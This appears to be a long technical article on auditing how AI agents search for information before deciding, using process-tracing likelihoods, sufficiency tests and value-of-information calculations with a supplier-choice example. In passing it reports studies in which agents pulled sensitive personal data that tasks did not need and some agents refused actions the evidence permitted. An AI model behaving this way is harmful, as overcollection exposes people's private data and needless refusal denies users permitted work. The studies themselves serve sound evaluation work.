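Summary measures discard most of the sequence. An auditor can use the whole sequence by writing each strategy as a probability distribution over the agent's next action, including stopping, given what the agent has read so far. The likelihood of a log under a strategy is the product of the probabilities that the strategy assigns to the logged actions, and the strategy with the highest likelihood fits the log best.

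The distributions have to allow for mistakes, because otherwise a single stray look-up would reduce a strategy's likelihood to zero. Suppose that at each step the agent follows its strategy with probability 0.9, choosing at random if the strategy allows several cells. With probability 0.1, it picks at random from the unread cells and the option to stop. Under the lexicographic rule, the probability that the first look-up is A's price is 0.9/4 + 0.1/17, or about 0.23. The probability that the agent reads A's rating after all four prices is only 0.1/13, or about 0.008, because the rule requires it to stop at that point.

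One candidate might be a shortlist rule, under which the agent reads all prices, then the ratings of the two cheapest suppliers, and then chooses. The likelihood of the six look-ups and the stop under this rule is 0.231 × 0.306 × 0.457 × 0.907 × 0.458 × 0.908 × 0.909 ≈ 0.011. The same calculation for other candidates gives:

| Strategy | Likelihood of the log |
|---|---|
| Shortlist | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
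| Weighted additive, one attribute at a time | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Lexicographic | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Random search | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Weighted additive, one supplier at a time | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The log is about 6,500 times as probable under the shortlist rule as under the lexicographic rule. The attribute-by-attribute version of the weighted additive rule accounts for all six look-ups but scores lower, mainly because the agent stopped ten cells early. An auditor who recorded the look-ups but not the stop would miss this evidence. The auditor can add the final choice as one more factor, which helps when two strategies, such as weighted additive and equal weights, predict the same look-ups.

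But these numbers are biased toward the shortlist rule, because it was written to fit this log. An auditor should choose the candidate strategies and their cutoffs using some of the runs, then compare likelihoods on the others. A more flexible strategy will nearly always fit better on the runs used to tune it, so a comparison on the same runs should at least include a penalty for each adjustable number. The 10% error rate is also assumed, and an auditor with real data should estimate it.

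*A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* (Jain, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) presents the most developed version of this approach, which it calls a computational microscope. The method uses click records from Mouselab-MDP, the planning version of Mouselab. In the main task, a participant moves a spider along one of six three-step paths. Each point on a path is worth between −$48 and +$48, and the values vary most at the ends of the paths. Clicking a point to reveal its value costs $1. A good planner therefore checks the end points first and stops after finding a large gain, while a short-sighted planner checks only the points next to the start.

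Jain and colleagues are the team that found 79 strategies by going through click records by hand. They describe each possible click with 51 features, such as how many steps ahead it looks and whether a good enough path has already turned up. A strategy *S* is a list of weights *w* on these features *f*. If *b* stands for what the participant has already seen, the probability of click *c* is

P(*c* | *b*, *S*) ∝ exp[(*w*₁*f*₁(*c*, *b*) + … + *w*₅₁*f*₅₁(*c*, *b*)) / τ]

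The temperature τ sets how strictly the participant follows the strategy. A low value concentrates the probability on the clicks the strategy favours, and a high value makes all clicks nearly equally likely.

One trial may contain only a few clicks, so the method also uses the neighbouring trials. It assumes that a participant keeps one strategy throughout a trial, then either repeats it with some fixed probability or switches to any of the others. This is a hidden Markov model, in which the strategies are hidden and each one produces a visible sequence of clicks. A standard algorithm finds the most probable sequence of strategies. This part of the method doesn't suit an agent that starts every run from an empty context, since the agent can't remember earlier runs. For such an agent, an auditor only needs to estimate how often it uses each strategy across all runs.

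To test the method, the researchers simulated 2,500 participants who completed 31 trials each. The microscope identified the correct strategy in 80% of trials, and the correct one of 13 broader types in 92%. But the simulated participants used only strategies from the list, so the test could not show how the method handles other strategies. On records from real people, each click was 3 to 6 times as likely under the best-fitting strategy as under random clicking. In the main task, the average likelihood was 0.38 under the best-fitting strategy and 0.10 under random clicking. A likelihood of 0.38 is better than it sounds, because a strategy often allows several equally good clicks. For example, an agent that follows a lexicographic strategy perfectly has only a one-in-four chance of starting with A's price.

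The microscope also detected a difference that the researchers had deliberately created by giving some of the 164 participants in an experiment feedback on how they were planning. It classified 58% of trials as near-optimal planning among participants who received feedback, compared with 31% among those who did not.

Skirzyński and colleagues tried to automate the analysis of click records, which takes a long time by hand. Their program first groups similar click sequences. For each group, it searches for a logical formula that accepts the clicks people made and rejects others they could have made. The formula is built from simple statements such as "this point is at the end of a path". The program then turns the formula into a procedure and translates it into English. In one example, the instruction is to click on unobserved end points until one of them reveals a 48. The program tries different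 numbers of groups and keeps the set of strategies that best balances fit against complexity. The researchers ran it ten times and chose the final strategies by majority rule.

On records that Jain and colleagues had already analyzed by hand, the program found four strategies, which covered about half of the relevant cases. Its descriptions were about as easy to understand as those written by people. An auditor could use it to get a first list of candidate strategies, but would still have to read the logs because it misses so many cases. Someone also has to write the program's vocabulary, which for the suppliers would need statements such as "the agent has read every price" and "this supplier is the cheapest so far".

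### Recording provisional choices

Look-ups alone often don't show why an agent stopped. A satisficing agent stops because it has found a good enough supplier, but another agent might stop at the same point because it has run out of steps. Economists can separate these cases by recording the option that a decision maker would choose at each moment. Caplin and Dean (2010), in *Enhanced Choice Experiments*, call these records choice process data.

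In one set of experiments, people chose among 10, 20 or 40 sums of money. Each sum appeared as an arithmetic expression, such as seven plus three minus two, so participants had to work out its value. They could change their selection as often as they liked for two minutes. The computer then picked a random moment from those two minutes, and the participant's selection at that moment became their choice for the round. Participants therefore had an incentive to keep the best sum they had found so far selected at all times.

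Caplin and Dean use these data to test two models. In the first, a person examines options one after another and always holds the best so far, so every switch should be to an option of higher value. Judged against simulated random choices, 72 of the 76 participants were consistent enough to count as searching this way. The second model adds satisficing, which means the person searches until they find an option above some fixed value, the reservation level, and then stops. Under this model, a person whose final choice is below that level must have examined every option. About 77% of observations fitted the reservation levels that the researchers estimated for each condition. Because those estimates came from the same experiments, the figure measures how well the model fits, not how well it predicts.

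Final choices alone could not have tested either model. Participants missed the best sum in 44% of rounds, but any set of choices could come from a satisficer who has a reservation level of zero and takes whichever option they examine first.

An auditor can collect the same data by giving the agent a tool for setting its current choice and telling it that the run may end at any time, making that choice final. Suppose that in one run the agent selects supplier B, with a weighted total of 6.6, and keeps searching. In another it selects D, with a total of 6.0, and stops without opening the other suppliers. No single reservation level on the weighted total fits both runs. But satisficing in Simon's original sense sets a minimum for each attribute, and an agent that required scores of at least 5 on price, rating and delivery time would reject B for its slow delivery and accept D. The auditor needs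 to test for both a minimum total and separate minimums for each attribute before ruling out satisficing.

Asking for provisional choices could change the search, as other recording methods do. Caplin and Dean report a version of the experiment in which only the final selection counted. Participants missed the best sum in 38% of rounds, compared with 44% when provisional choices also counted, and the distribution of choices differed significantly in 12 of the 60 sets of options. The effect on people was modest. It could be larger for an agent, because a request to name the best supplier so far may prompt a comparison that the agent would not otherwise have made. A set of runs without the extra tool would show whether the request changes the agent's search.

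### Asking for the rule and testing it

Reisen and colleagues combined search records with people's own accounts in a method they call interactive process tracing. A student choosing a phone first picks the attributes that matter, then makes a series of choices while the computer records what they look up, and finally works with an experimenter to turn their strategy into exact instructions. If the student says they rejected phones that were too expensive, the experimenter asks for the price cutoff. One student's rule was to remove phones that lacked text messaging and had a standby time under 300 hours, give the rest 3 points for vibration, 2 for mobile data and 1 for Bluetooth, and choose the phone with the highest score.

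The researchers then applied each rule to the student's own choices among four phones. In the first experiment, the rules reproduced 73% of these choices. Random guessing would have reproduced 25%, and applying one student's rule to everyone else's choices reproduced 34%, so the rules captured something specific to each student. Standard strategies did less well, even though they used each student's own ranking of the attributes. Versions of the weighted additive rule reproduced 55% to 57% of choices, and versions of take-the-best reproduced 47% to 51%. Picking the best standard strategy for each student afterwards raised the figure to 66%.

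In the second experiment, in which students could also decline to choose, the rules reproduced 66% of decisions. The rules missed some decisions because the students were inconsistent, making the same decision in only 73% of repeated trials. The rules matched 78% of the decisions in trials that students decided consistently and 40% in the others. An auditor should therefore have the agent repeat some choices before judging a rule, because no fixed rule can reproduce decisions that vary under identical conditions.

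The rules matched the students' look-ups less well than they matched their choices. In two thirds of trials in the first experiment, students kept reading about a phone after their rule should have eliminated it. In the second, they looked up about 50% more information than their rule required, although they missed only about 18% of what it required. Reisen and colleagues suggest that people may look around before settling on a strategy. They also acknowledge that students may have constructed their rules only when the experimenter asked for them.

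These students often read more than they used, which weakens any test that counts an unnecessary look-up as strong evidence against a strategy. The lexicographic rule received a very low likelihood above because the agent read two ratings the rule did not need. If agents also often read more than they use, the model should give such look-ups a higher probability, which would shrink the gap between the lexicographic and shortlist rules.

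After an agent has made a series of choices, the auditor can ask it to write its rule as a short program, then run the program on choices the agent has not yet made. The auditor should ask while the earlier look-ups are still in the agent's context, because an agent that receives the log in a fresh session can only guess the rule from the log, as the auditor does. Students earned 1 Swiss franc in the first experiment and 1.50 in the second for each choice their rule reproduced, which gave them a reason to be exact. The auditor can't rely on such an incentive with an agent, and should judge the program only by how well it predicts the agent's choices.

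### Mixed strategies and strategies missing from the list

Most of the students combined elimination with adding up scores (22 of 31 in the first experiment and 17 of 27 in the second). The Payne index does not work for mixed strategies like this. Suppose an agent reads all four prices, drops C and D, and then reads the other three attributes of A, followed by those of B. It makes three attribute-wise and four option-wise transitions, which gives an index of 0.14 and a corrected score of 0.5. Both measures make the search look random, although it is highly organised.

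One remedy is to compare the two halves of the log. An index by the consumer researcher Van Raaij subtracts the number of transitions of one kind in the second half of the search from the number in the first half, then divides by the total number of transitions. In the example, all three attribute-wise transitions come early and all four option-wise ones come late. Perkovic and colleagues instead look for unbroken stretches of option-wise or attribute-wise search. Their index adds up the lengths of these stretches, discounts each by the probability that it would arise by chance, and divides by the length of the whole sequence. The result is close to 0 for random search and close to 1 for systematic search in either direction. They tested the index by tracking the eyes of 32 people who chose the most healthful of four options, with the information arranged either neatly or at random, and report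 that the results confirmed its validity.

With likelihoods, the auditor can add the mixture to the list as a separate strategy, or model a change of strategy at any step and find the step that fits best. Each extra switch makes the model more flexible, so it is justified only if it improves predictions on runs that the auditor did not use for fitting. The computational microscope does not allow for switches within a trial, except where one of its 79 strategies already has several stages.

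An agent may also use different strategies in different runs. If it follows the lexicographic rule in half of its runs and the textbook weighted additive rule in the other half, its average Payne index is 0, which describes none of its runs. The auditor should look at the distribution of scores before averaging them, and estimate the share of runs that each strategy explains.

A strategy missing from the list is harder to notice, because one of the listed strategies will always have the highest likelihood. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies*, for example, describes a Mouselab-MDP task whose best strategy people were unlikely to know beforehand. One end point of the promising branch always hid +50 and another −50, so after finding the branch a participant needed to pay to reveal only one of the two. Fewer than 1% of the 349 participants used this strategy on the first trial,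 and about 29% did on the last of 120. The list of 79 strategies did not include it, but did include a similar one that checks all the nearby points and then one end point at random. A classifier limited to the list would probably have assigned these participants to the similar strategy and missed the inference from one end point to the other that made the new strategy efficient.

The same researchers also compared models of how people learned the task. A model that could only choose among the 79 strategies fit best for fewer than 1% of participants, while models that gradually adjusted the weights on individual features fit best for about 61%. The models differed in how they learned as well as in which strategies they allowed, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the missing strategy. Dropping the list and tracking the weights directly would solve the problem in principle. Jain and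 colleagues decided against it because they considered the inference very difficult and poorly defined, and thought the result would depend on their rather arbitrary choice of features.

Auditors can guard against a missing strategy by including random search among the candidates, as Jain and colleagues did, and by checking how well the best-fitting strategy matches the logs in absolute terms. To check this, they can simulate a few hundred logs from that strategy and compare them with the real ones. If the real agent checks warranties in 30% of its runs and the simulated agent almost never does, the strategy is wrong in at least that respect, even if it fits much better than the other candidates. Reading the logs it fits worst is then the quickest way to find out what to add.

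## Judging whether the agent saw enough to choose

An agent can follow a sensible strategy and still buy before it has read enough. An auditor can judge this by coverage, sufficiency or worth. Coverage is the share of cells the agent read, which the auditor can calculate from the log and a list of the available cells. The information is sufficient if no possible values of the unread cells would change the best choice. Checking this also requires the weights and the range of possible values. Another look-up is worth making if its expected gain exceeds the value of the resources it uses. To check this, the auditor needs probabilities and an estimate of that value for each look-up.

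### Why coverage is a poor guide

Low coverage is harmless when the unread cells don't matter. If the supplier database had twelve more attributes that the company gave no weight, an agent that read only the original sixteen cells would have 25% coverage but would still have seen everything relevant to the choice.

An agent with high coverage can still miss the deciding fact. Suppose it reads every cell except supplier A's warranty, a coverage of 94%. A's other scores add up to 6.4, and the warranty can add anything from 0 to 1. Suppliers B and C both total 6.6, so A is the best choice only if its warranty adds at least 0.2. The purchase therefore depends on warranty, even though it is the least important attribute. Strict requirements matter even more, because if the company may not buy from a supplier without a safety certificate, a supplier whose certificate the agent didn't check could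 be ruled out however large its lead.

The auditor calculates the leading option's lowest possible total and each rival's highest possible total. The information is sufficient if no rival's highest total exceeds the leader's lowest. In the earlier example, the agent read four prices and two ratings before buying from A. If scores run from 0 to 10, A's total could have been as low as 5.4, while B's could have been as high as 8.2, C's 7.6 and D's 8.4. The agent chose the best supplier, but its information was far from sufficient. With the actual scores, the smallest sufficient set contains 13 of the 16 cells. The agent could have skipped only D's delivery time and warranty, and either C's rating or its warranty.

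*Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information* (2023) defines a necessary winner as a candidate who wins however the missing preferences turn out, and a possible winner as one who wins in at least one case. When the agent stopped, A and the other three suppliers were all possible winners.

A correct choice is weak evidence that an agent saw enough. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested four fact-checking systems on 300 claims after replacing the relevant evidence with items written for other claims. The systems still reached verdicts on 21 to 43 claims each, and 63% to 81% of those verdicts matched the reference answer.

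### The cost of stopping early

Suppose an agent is choosing between options A and B on three attributes with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and all values lie between 0 and 1. It has read the first two attributes. A has values of 0.9 and 0.7, and B has 0.4 and 0.5. A's lead is

0.5 × (0.9 − 0.4) + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.31

The third attribute can reduce A's lead by at most 0.2, which happens if A's value is 0 and B's is 1. A would still be ahead by 0.11, so the agent may stop with a coverage of 67%.

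Now suppose B's first two values are both 0.7, which reduces A's lead to 0.10. If *a* and *b* are the unread values of A and B, B is better when 0.2(*b* − *a*) > 0.10, that is, when *b* exceeds *a* by more than 0.5. Suppose the unread values are independent and uniform, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The possible pairs (*a*, *b*) then form a square of area 1, and the pairs for which B is better form a triangle in one corner, with two sides of length 0.5. The triangle's area is 0.5 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.125, so choosing A has a 12.5% chance of being wrong.

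Most of these mistakes are small. If *d* is the difference *b* − *a*, the regret from choosing A is 0.2*d* − 0.10 when *d* is above 0.5, and zero otherwise. Positive values of *d* have a density of 1 − *d*, so the expected regret is

∫ 0.2(*d* − 0.5)(1 − *d*) d*d*, from 0.5 to 1, = 0.2 × 0.5³/6 ≈ 0.0042

The same calculation for any lead *L* up to 0.2 gives an error probability of (1 − *L*/0.2)²/2 and an expected regret of 0.2(1 − *L*/0.2)³/6:

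| A's lead | Probability that B is better | Expected regret | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0333 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 28.1% | 0.0141 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 12.5% | 0.0042 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 3.1% | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 or more | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The expected regret of 0.0042 is also the expected value of perfect information, which is the average improvement in the choice if the agent learned both unread values first. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) applies this idea to people searching through documents. Stopping is optimal if even perfect information is worth no more than the price of the next document. The paper also notes that the loss and the price must be in the same units.

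Suppose the company values the difference between a total of 0 and a total of 1 at $1,000. The expected regret is then $4.17. If a look-up costs 5 cents, the agent should read both values. If it costs $5, the agent should stop, because a single look-up costs more than perfect information is worth.

At $2.50 per look-up, reading both values costs $5, which is too much. But the agent can read A's value first and pay for B's only if A's is below about 0.34. This plan costs $3.35 on average and improves the choice by $4.03, so it is worth following. Searching this way is worthwhile until the price reaches about $3.01 per look-up.

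An agent that considers only one look-up at a time would miss this plan. Suppose it reads A's value and then chooses immediately. Even if that value is 0, B's unread value is 0.5 on average, which is just enough for B to tie with A. Reading A's value alone can't give the agent a reason to switch, so it is worth nothing, and the same is true of reading B's value alone.

*Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) states the general rule that a test run before choosing a route has no value for the decision if the same route is best whatever the test shows. It also warns that several tests can be useful together even when none seems worth its cost alone. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) avoids this problem by working backwards from the last possible step and comparing the cost of stopping at each step with the expected cost of continuing. An auditor who finds that the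 next look-up was worthless should therefore check whether a longer series of look-ups would have been worthwhile before concluding that the agent was right to stop.

The results also depend on the assumed probabilities. If the third attribute is a yes-or-no property that exactly one of the two options has, and each is equally likely to have it, the error probability rises from 12.5% to 50% and the expected regret from 0.0042 to 0.05. If the two options always have the same value, the error probability and expected regret are zero. An auditor with records of past purchases should use the values in those records rather than assume a uniform distribution.

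Expected regret can also be low when there is a small chance of a serious loss. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) handles this by letting an agent proceed only if its expected loss is acceptable and the probability of a loss above some threshold is below a limit. With a lead of 0.10, choosing A has a 3.1% chance of losing more than 0.05. A company that allowed only a 1% chance of such a loss would want the agent to read on, even at a price above $3.01.

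### Which missing facts mattered

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) calculated what individual missing facts were worth to an agent. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, contains 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and incomplete or outdated records. It can question a simulated operator who knows the missing facts but reveals one only when asked about a specific object, such as a particular vehicle. The researchers modeled the operator's replies on 79 sessions in which people played the role.

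A solver, a program that finds the best plan for a fully specified problem, then calculates the value of each fact. A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to a maximum of 1. To value a fact, the solver considers the problem with the fact and without it. Each possible plan has a loss in both versions, and the solver looks for the plan whose larger loss is smallest:

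regret of a fact = min over plans *x* of max{loss of *x* without the fact, loss of *x* with the fact}

The regret is zero if one plan is best in both versions, so information that changes the expected profit isn't always worth asking for. In a task about blending candy, for example, the records contain outdated prices for glucose syrup and maltose. With all the correct prices, the best possible profit is $2,800. With the old price for glucose syrup, it appears to be $3,250, but the best blend is the same, so the regret is zero. Correcting the maltose price changes the best blend, and that fact has a regret of 0.093.

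The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about shared rides, one vehicle has to return at 10:00 instead of 11:40. This fact has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other missing facts. For a 25-minute limit on rides, the regrets are 0 and 0.141 respectively. Tang and colleagues count a fact as relevant if either figure is above zero.

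An auditor can use the same method for suppliers, with two adjustments. A hidden cell has no outdated value to compare with the true one, so the auditor has to choose a range of plausible values. The formula also gives only the worst-case regret and doesn't use probabilities. In the example with a lead of 0.10, the worst-case regret is 0.10, or 24 times the expected regret. The worst case is more useful when the auditor doesn't know how likely each value is.

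To test whether agents recognize relevant facts, Tang and colleagues included "twins", facts that sound just as important but don't change the best plan. In the shared-ride task, the twin is the other vehicle's return time. An agent that thinks about its plan should learn more relevant facts than twins.

The four tested models did so only slightly or not at all. When GPT-6.1 Sol received every fact at the start, its average loss was 0.03. When it had to ask, its first plan had an average loss of 0.60 and could not be carried out on 58% of tasks. It learned 52% of the relevant facts and 41% of the twins. On the 17 large tasks with exact regret values, it asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned only 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. GLM-5.3 Flash asked 0.6 questions per task and learned almost nothing.

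Asking many questions therefore did not make up for asking the wrong ones. It is uncertain how strongly the models preferred relevant facts, because each model attempted each task once and the margins of error for relevant facts and twins overlap. The effect of the missing information is much clearer, since all four models made far better plans when they received all the information at the start.

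### When a required source is missing

Many companies cannot calculate the regret of every fact, but they may know which sources a task requires. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a simpler test, counting a set of tools as sufficient if it includes every tool on the task's required list. This test is weaker than the one for unread cells, because an agent can have a tool without calling it. It also ignores what the agent finds, so a set that lacks a required tool fails even if an earlier result made that tool unnecessary.

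The researchers checked whether the test predicts success by running a customer service agent on 67 retail tasks. Seven tools let the agent read information, such as order and product details. They varied which of these the agent had, and always left it the tools for changing orders. Because the agent talks to a simulated customer, they also repeated the experiment with a different model playing that role:

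| Reading tools available | Success, first simulator | Success, second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Only the required ones | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| The required ones minus one | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Removing one required tool cut the agent's success rate from 0.67 to 0.24, even though the researchers always removed the required tool that a language model had rated least necessary. The agent still succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks, either because it found a way to work without the missing tool or because the list of required tools included one it didn't need. In the first run, giving the agent all seven tools seemed to do some harm, but the difference was not statistically significant and disappeared with the second simulator.

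Sufficiency alone doesn't settle when to stop acquiring tools, because tools have costs. Feng and colleagues score a set of tools as 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't, minus λ times the total cost, where λ is the price of one unit of cost. If the agent can add only one more tool, the tool is worth adding when

(increase in the probability of a sufficient set) / (cost of the tool) ≥ λ

In a simpler version, each tool adds its own value regardless of the others. Suppose one tool has value 0.8 and cost 4, another has value 0.5 and cost 1, and λ is 0.3. The first has a net value of 0.8 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.4 and the second 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.2, so only the second is worth having, although the first is more useful.

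The one-tool rule has the same weakness as judging one look-up at a time. If two required tools are missing, neither completes the set alone, so neither seems worth acquiring. The researchers' own method avoids this by comparing the current set with the best larger one. With this method, the agent received 4.4 reading tools on average and succeeded on 67% of tasks in the first run and 63% in the second.

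An auditor can also remove a fact to test whether the agent notices the gap. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) deletes facts from ordinary tool results and restores them only if the agent makes a valid query with a separate audit tool. Each task has two versions, and the requested action is permitted in only one of them. The records show whether an agent never looked for the missing evidence, acted before getting it, or recovered it and still acted wrongly. Some agents also refuse to act even when the evidence shows that the action is permitted.

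### Reading too much

Reading more than necessary can also be a failure, but the auditor should judge it by what the agent knew at the time. An agent that reads all sixteen supplier cells reads three more than the smallest sufficient set, but it can't tell which three to skip without knowing the other values. A look-up is clearly excessive if the agent already had sufficient information. For example, reading the third attribute when A leads by 0.31 costs money and can't improve the choice.

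Personal data calls for a stricter standard, because acquiring it can create a risk even if looking it up takes no effort. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) built 1,182 test cases to measure how often agents acquire sensitive information that a task doesn't need. They defined a minimum scope for each case before testing any model. An item belongs in the scope only if the agent can't complete the task correctly without it, so the scope excludes information that would merely confirm an answer. Some tasks have several valid minimum scopes.

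In one case, a hospital assistant has to report two laboratory values. It can request those two fields or use `fields="*"` to get the whole record, which also contains the patient's national identity number and home address. The log contains both the request and the result, so the auditor can tell that the agent chose the broad request when a narrow one was available.

The main measure, the Content Exposure Rate, is the share of cases in which at least one tool result contained a listed sensitive item from outside the minimum scope. It ranged from 6.8% for Llama 3.2 3B to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama's low rate partly reflects its limited ability, since it completed only 54% of the tasks, compared with 86% for Claude Sonnet 4. Across the ten models, those that completed more tasks also tended to acquire more data they didn't need. An auditor should report exposure alongside task completion,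 because an agent that does very little will otherwise appear careful.

Telling the models to protect private data helped only partly, reducing the rate from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These were the newest models tested, so current agents may have different rates. Zhang and colleagues recommend restricting which fields the tools can return, since an agent can't undo acquiring data that is already in its context.

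The minimum scope can exclude information that meets the standard of worth. For example, a second source that confirms a supplier's safety certificate may be well worth reading if the first is unreliable, but a scope that excludes confirmation would rule it out. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the workflow's owner set the scope with a privacy reviewer or other expert, rather than leave it to the agent.

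### When the evidence is in the wrong form

An agent can also have every relevant fact and still be unable to compare the options. Suppose supplier A lists its price in dollars per part, while supplier B lists its price in euros per box of twelve. An agent that reads both pages has full coverage of price, but it can't tell which supplier is cheaper until it converts the figures.

*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) distinguishes three ways an agent can prepare evidence for a decision: acquiring missing evidence, transforming what it already has, and probing, which means creating a situation that produces new evidence. Converting the prices is a transformation. Ordering a sample part from each supplier and testing it would be a probe, because no page contains the result. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

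It applies the standard rule for the value of information, which the decision theorist Ronald Howard published in 1966. Let *I* be the agent's current evidence, *I*ₑ its evidence after some action *e*, *c*(*e*) the cost of the action, and *V* the expected value of the choice the agent would then make. The agent should take the action that maximizes

E[*V*(*I*ₑ)] − *c*(*e*)

and choose immediately if no action beats doing nothing. *V* depends on the agent as well as on the evidence. A table with all prices in the same currency may be worth nothing to an agent that converts them reliably, and a great deal to one that makes arithmetic mistakes. The rule also covers only the actions that the agent's tools allow. If the agent has search tools but no calculator, the auditor may find that it chose the best available action and still wasn't ready to decide.

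Liu and colleagues argue that a list of tool calls is not enough to audit this kind of preparation. They would also record the pending decision, the agent's evidence before and after each action, and the change it expected. For the suppliers, an auditor could record in the inspection log each time the agent converts or rearranges values, with the cells it used and the result. Cells the agent never made comparable should not count towards sufficient information.

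### When the user's weights are unknown

Every test of sufficiency in the supplier example used exact weights, but the company told the agent only the attributes' order of importance. Many sets of weights fit that order, and the same information may be sufficient under some of them but not others.

The auditor can repeat the test over a range of weights. In the example with a lead of 0.31, A is ahead by 0.5 on the first attribute and 0.2 on the second, and in the worst case it is behind by 1 on the third. If the weights are *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, A's smallest possible lead is

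0.5*w*₁ + 0.2*w*₂ − *w*₃

Suppose each weight could be up to 0.05 higher or lower than the original 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as long as they add up to 1. The least favourable combination for A is 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, which leaves it ahead by 0.035, so the information is still sufficient. If each weight could differ by 0.10, the least favourable combination is 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. A could then be behind by 0.04, so the agent would need to read more. Because the formula is a weighted sum, its lowest value is always at a corner of the range, so the auditor only has to check the corners.

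Reading more doesn't help if only the weights are in doubt. With four attributes in a known order of importance, the corners are the cases in which the first one, two, three or four attributes share all the weight equally. Every other set of weights in that order is a mixture of these. For the four suppliers, the totals are:

| Attributes sharing the weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
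| Price | 9.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Price, rating | 7.50 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 5.50 |
| Price, rating, delivery | 6.67 | 6.33 | 7.00 | 6.67 |
| All four | 6.25 | 6.25 | 7.00 | 5.75 |

A is at least as good as B and D in every row, so neither can score higher than A under any weights that keep this order. But C is better than A in the last two rows. An agent that had read all sixteen cells would still not know whether the company should buy from A or C.

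The auditor can narrow the range of possible weights with comparisons that the company has already made. *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (2024) uses robust ordinal regression, which keeps only the weights that agree with a person's stated preferences. In its example, a dean says that one student is at least as good as another, which rules out any weights that would rank them the other way. If the company once preferred a supplier with scores of 8, 5, 5 and 5 to one with scores of 5, 8, 7 and 5, its weights must satisfy 3*w*₁ ≥ 3*w*₂ + 2*w*₃. Together with the order of importance, this makes A at least as good as C for all remaining weights. A past purchase is weaker evidence than a stated preference, since the company might have bought from the first supplier because the other was out of stock.

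If the range stays wide, the auditor can still calculate how much each choice could lose. Buying from A loses at most 0.75 points on the ten-point scale, when all weights are equal, whereas buying from C could lose 5 points, when only price matters, so A is safer. If every set of weights in the stated order is equally likely, A has about a 91% chance of being best, and the expected regret from choosing it is about 0.018 points. But the company never said that they were equally likely, so these two figures are less reliable than the maximum losses.

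The agent could also ask the company about its weights. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort it takes from the user. In tests that included flight booking and online shopping, the method matched or outperformed the best hand-tuned alternatives. If the full ten-point range is worth $1,000 to the company, learning the exact weights would improve the choice between A and C by about $1.78 on average, which might justify a one-click question but probably not a meeting.

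When nobody can supply the weights, the auditor can only state which weights would justify the agent's choice. If warranty has a weight of 0.1, for example, A is better than C whenever the weight of price is above about 0.36. The company can then decide whether price matters that much to it.

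## How agents search when their look-ups are recorded

The basket game described earlier, in which an agent pays to reveal the cells of a prize table, is the closest match to Mouselab in research on AI agents. The researchers who adapted it from an experiment with people have reported on it three times. *Superficial Alignment, Subtle Divergence, and Nudge Sensitivity in LLM Decision-Making*, a workshop paper (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2024), found that some models paid for far too much information while others chose without revealing anything. In 2025, Cherep and colleagues tested eight models with several kinds of nudge, which are ways of presenting options that steer people's choices without removing any. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) tested fourteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

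### Reading too much or almost nothing

In the latest version, each model played 300 to 340 games for each kind of nudge under each of three prompts. The first prompt contained only the instructions, the second also asked the model to reason step by step, and the third included twelve games played by people. The researchers compared the models with people who had played the same games in an earlier experiment.

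GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely revealed a cell, while GPT-4o Mini often revealed whole rows or columns. In games with no nudge and a fee of 2 points per cell, they averaged 146 and 143 points respectively, compared with 161 for people and 150 for random choice. GPT-4o Mini did worse than random choice because it lost more points to fees than it gained by choosing a better basket.

Cherep and colleagues compared how many cells people and models revealed using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, *D*. It is the largest difference, across all values of *n*, between the share of games in which people revealed *n* cells or fewer and the same share for a model. *D* ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Nearly all the models differed significantly from people, with *D* between 0.27 and 0.98.

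*D* doesn't show the direction of the difference. In the 2025 results, GPT-4o Mini reached 0.98 in one version of the game by revealing too much, and Claude 3 Haiku reached 0.98 in another by revealing too little. In the version where GPT-4o Mini reached 0.98, Claude 3 Haiku's value was only 0.19, which means it did not differ significantly from people. A model can therefore seem to search normally in one task and hardly at all in a similar one.

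In the games with a default option, an agent could score well despite searching poorly. It could accept a preselected basket at the start, or decline it and search as usual. The default was the basket with the most prizes before weighting, so it was often a good choice. It raised people's average to 175 points, and nearly all models earned between 175 and 179. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3 Mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose the default in every game, compared with 88% for people. In the 2025 results, these four models all averaged 179.54 points, as they would if each had accepted every default immediately and paid no fees. GPT-4o Mini scored higher than people, although it had probably looked up nothing.

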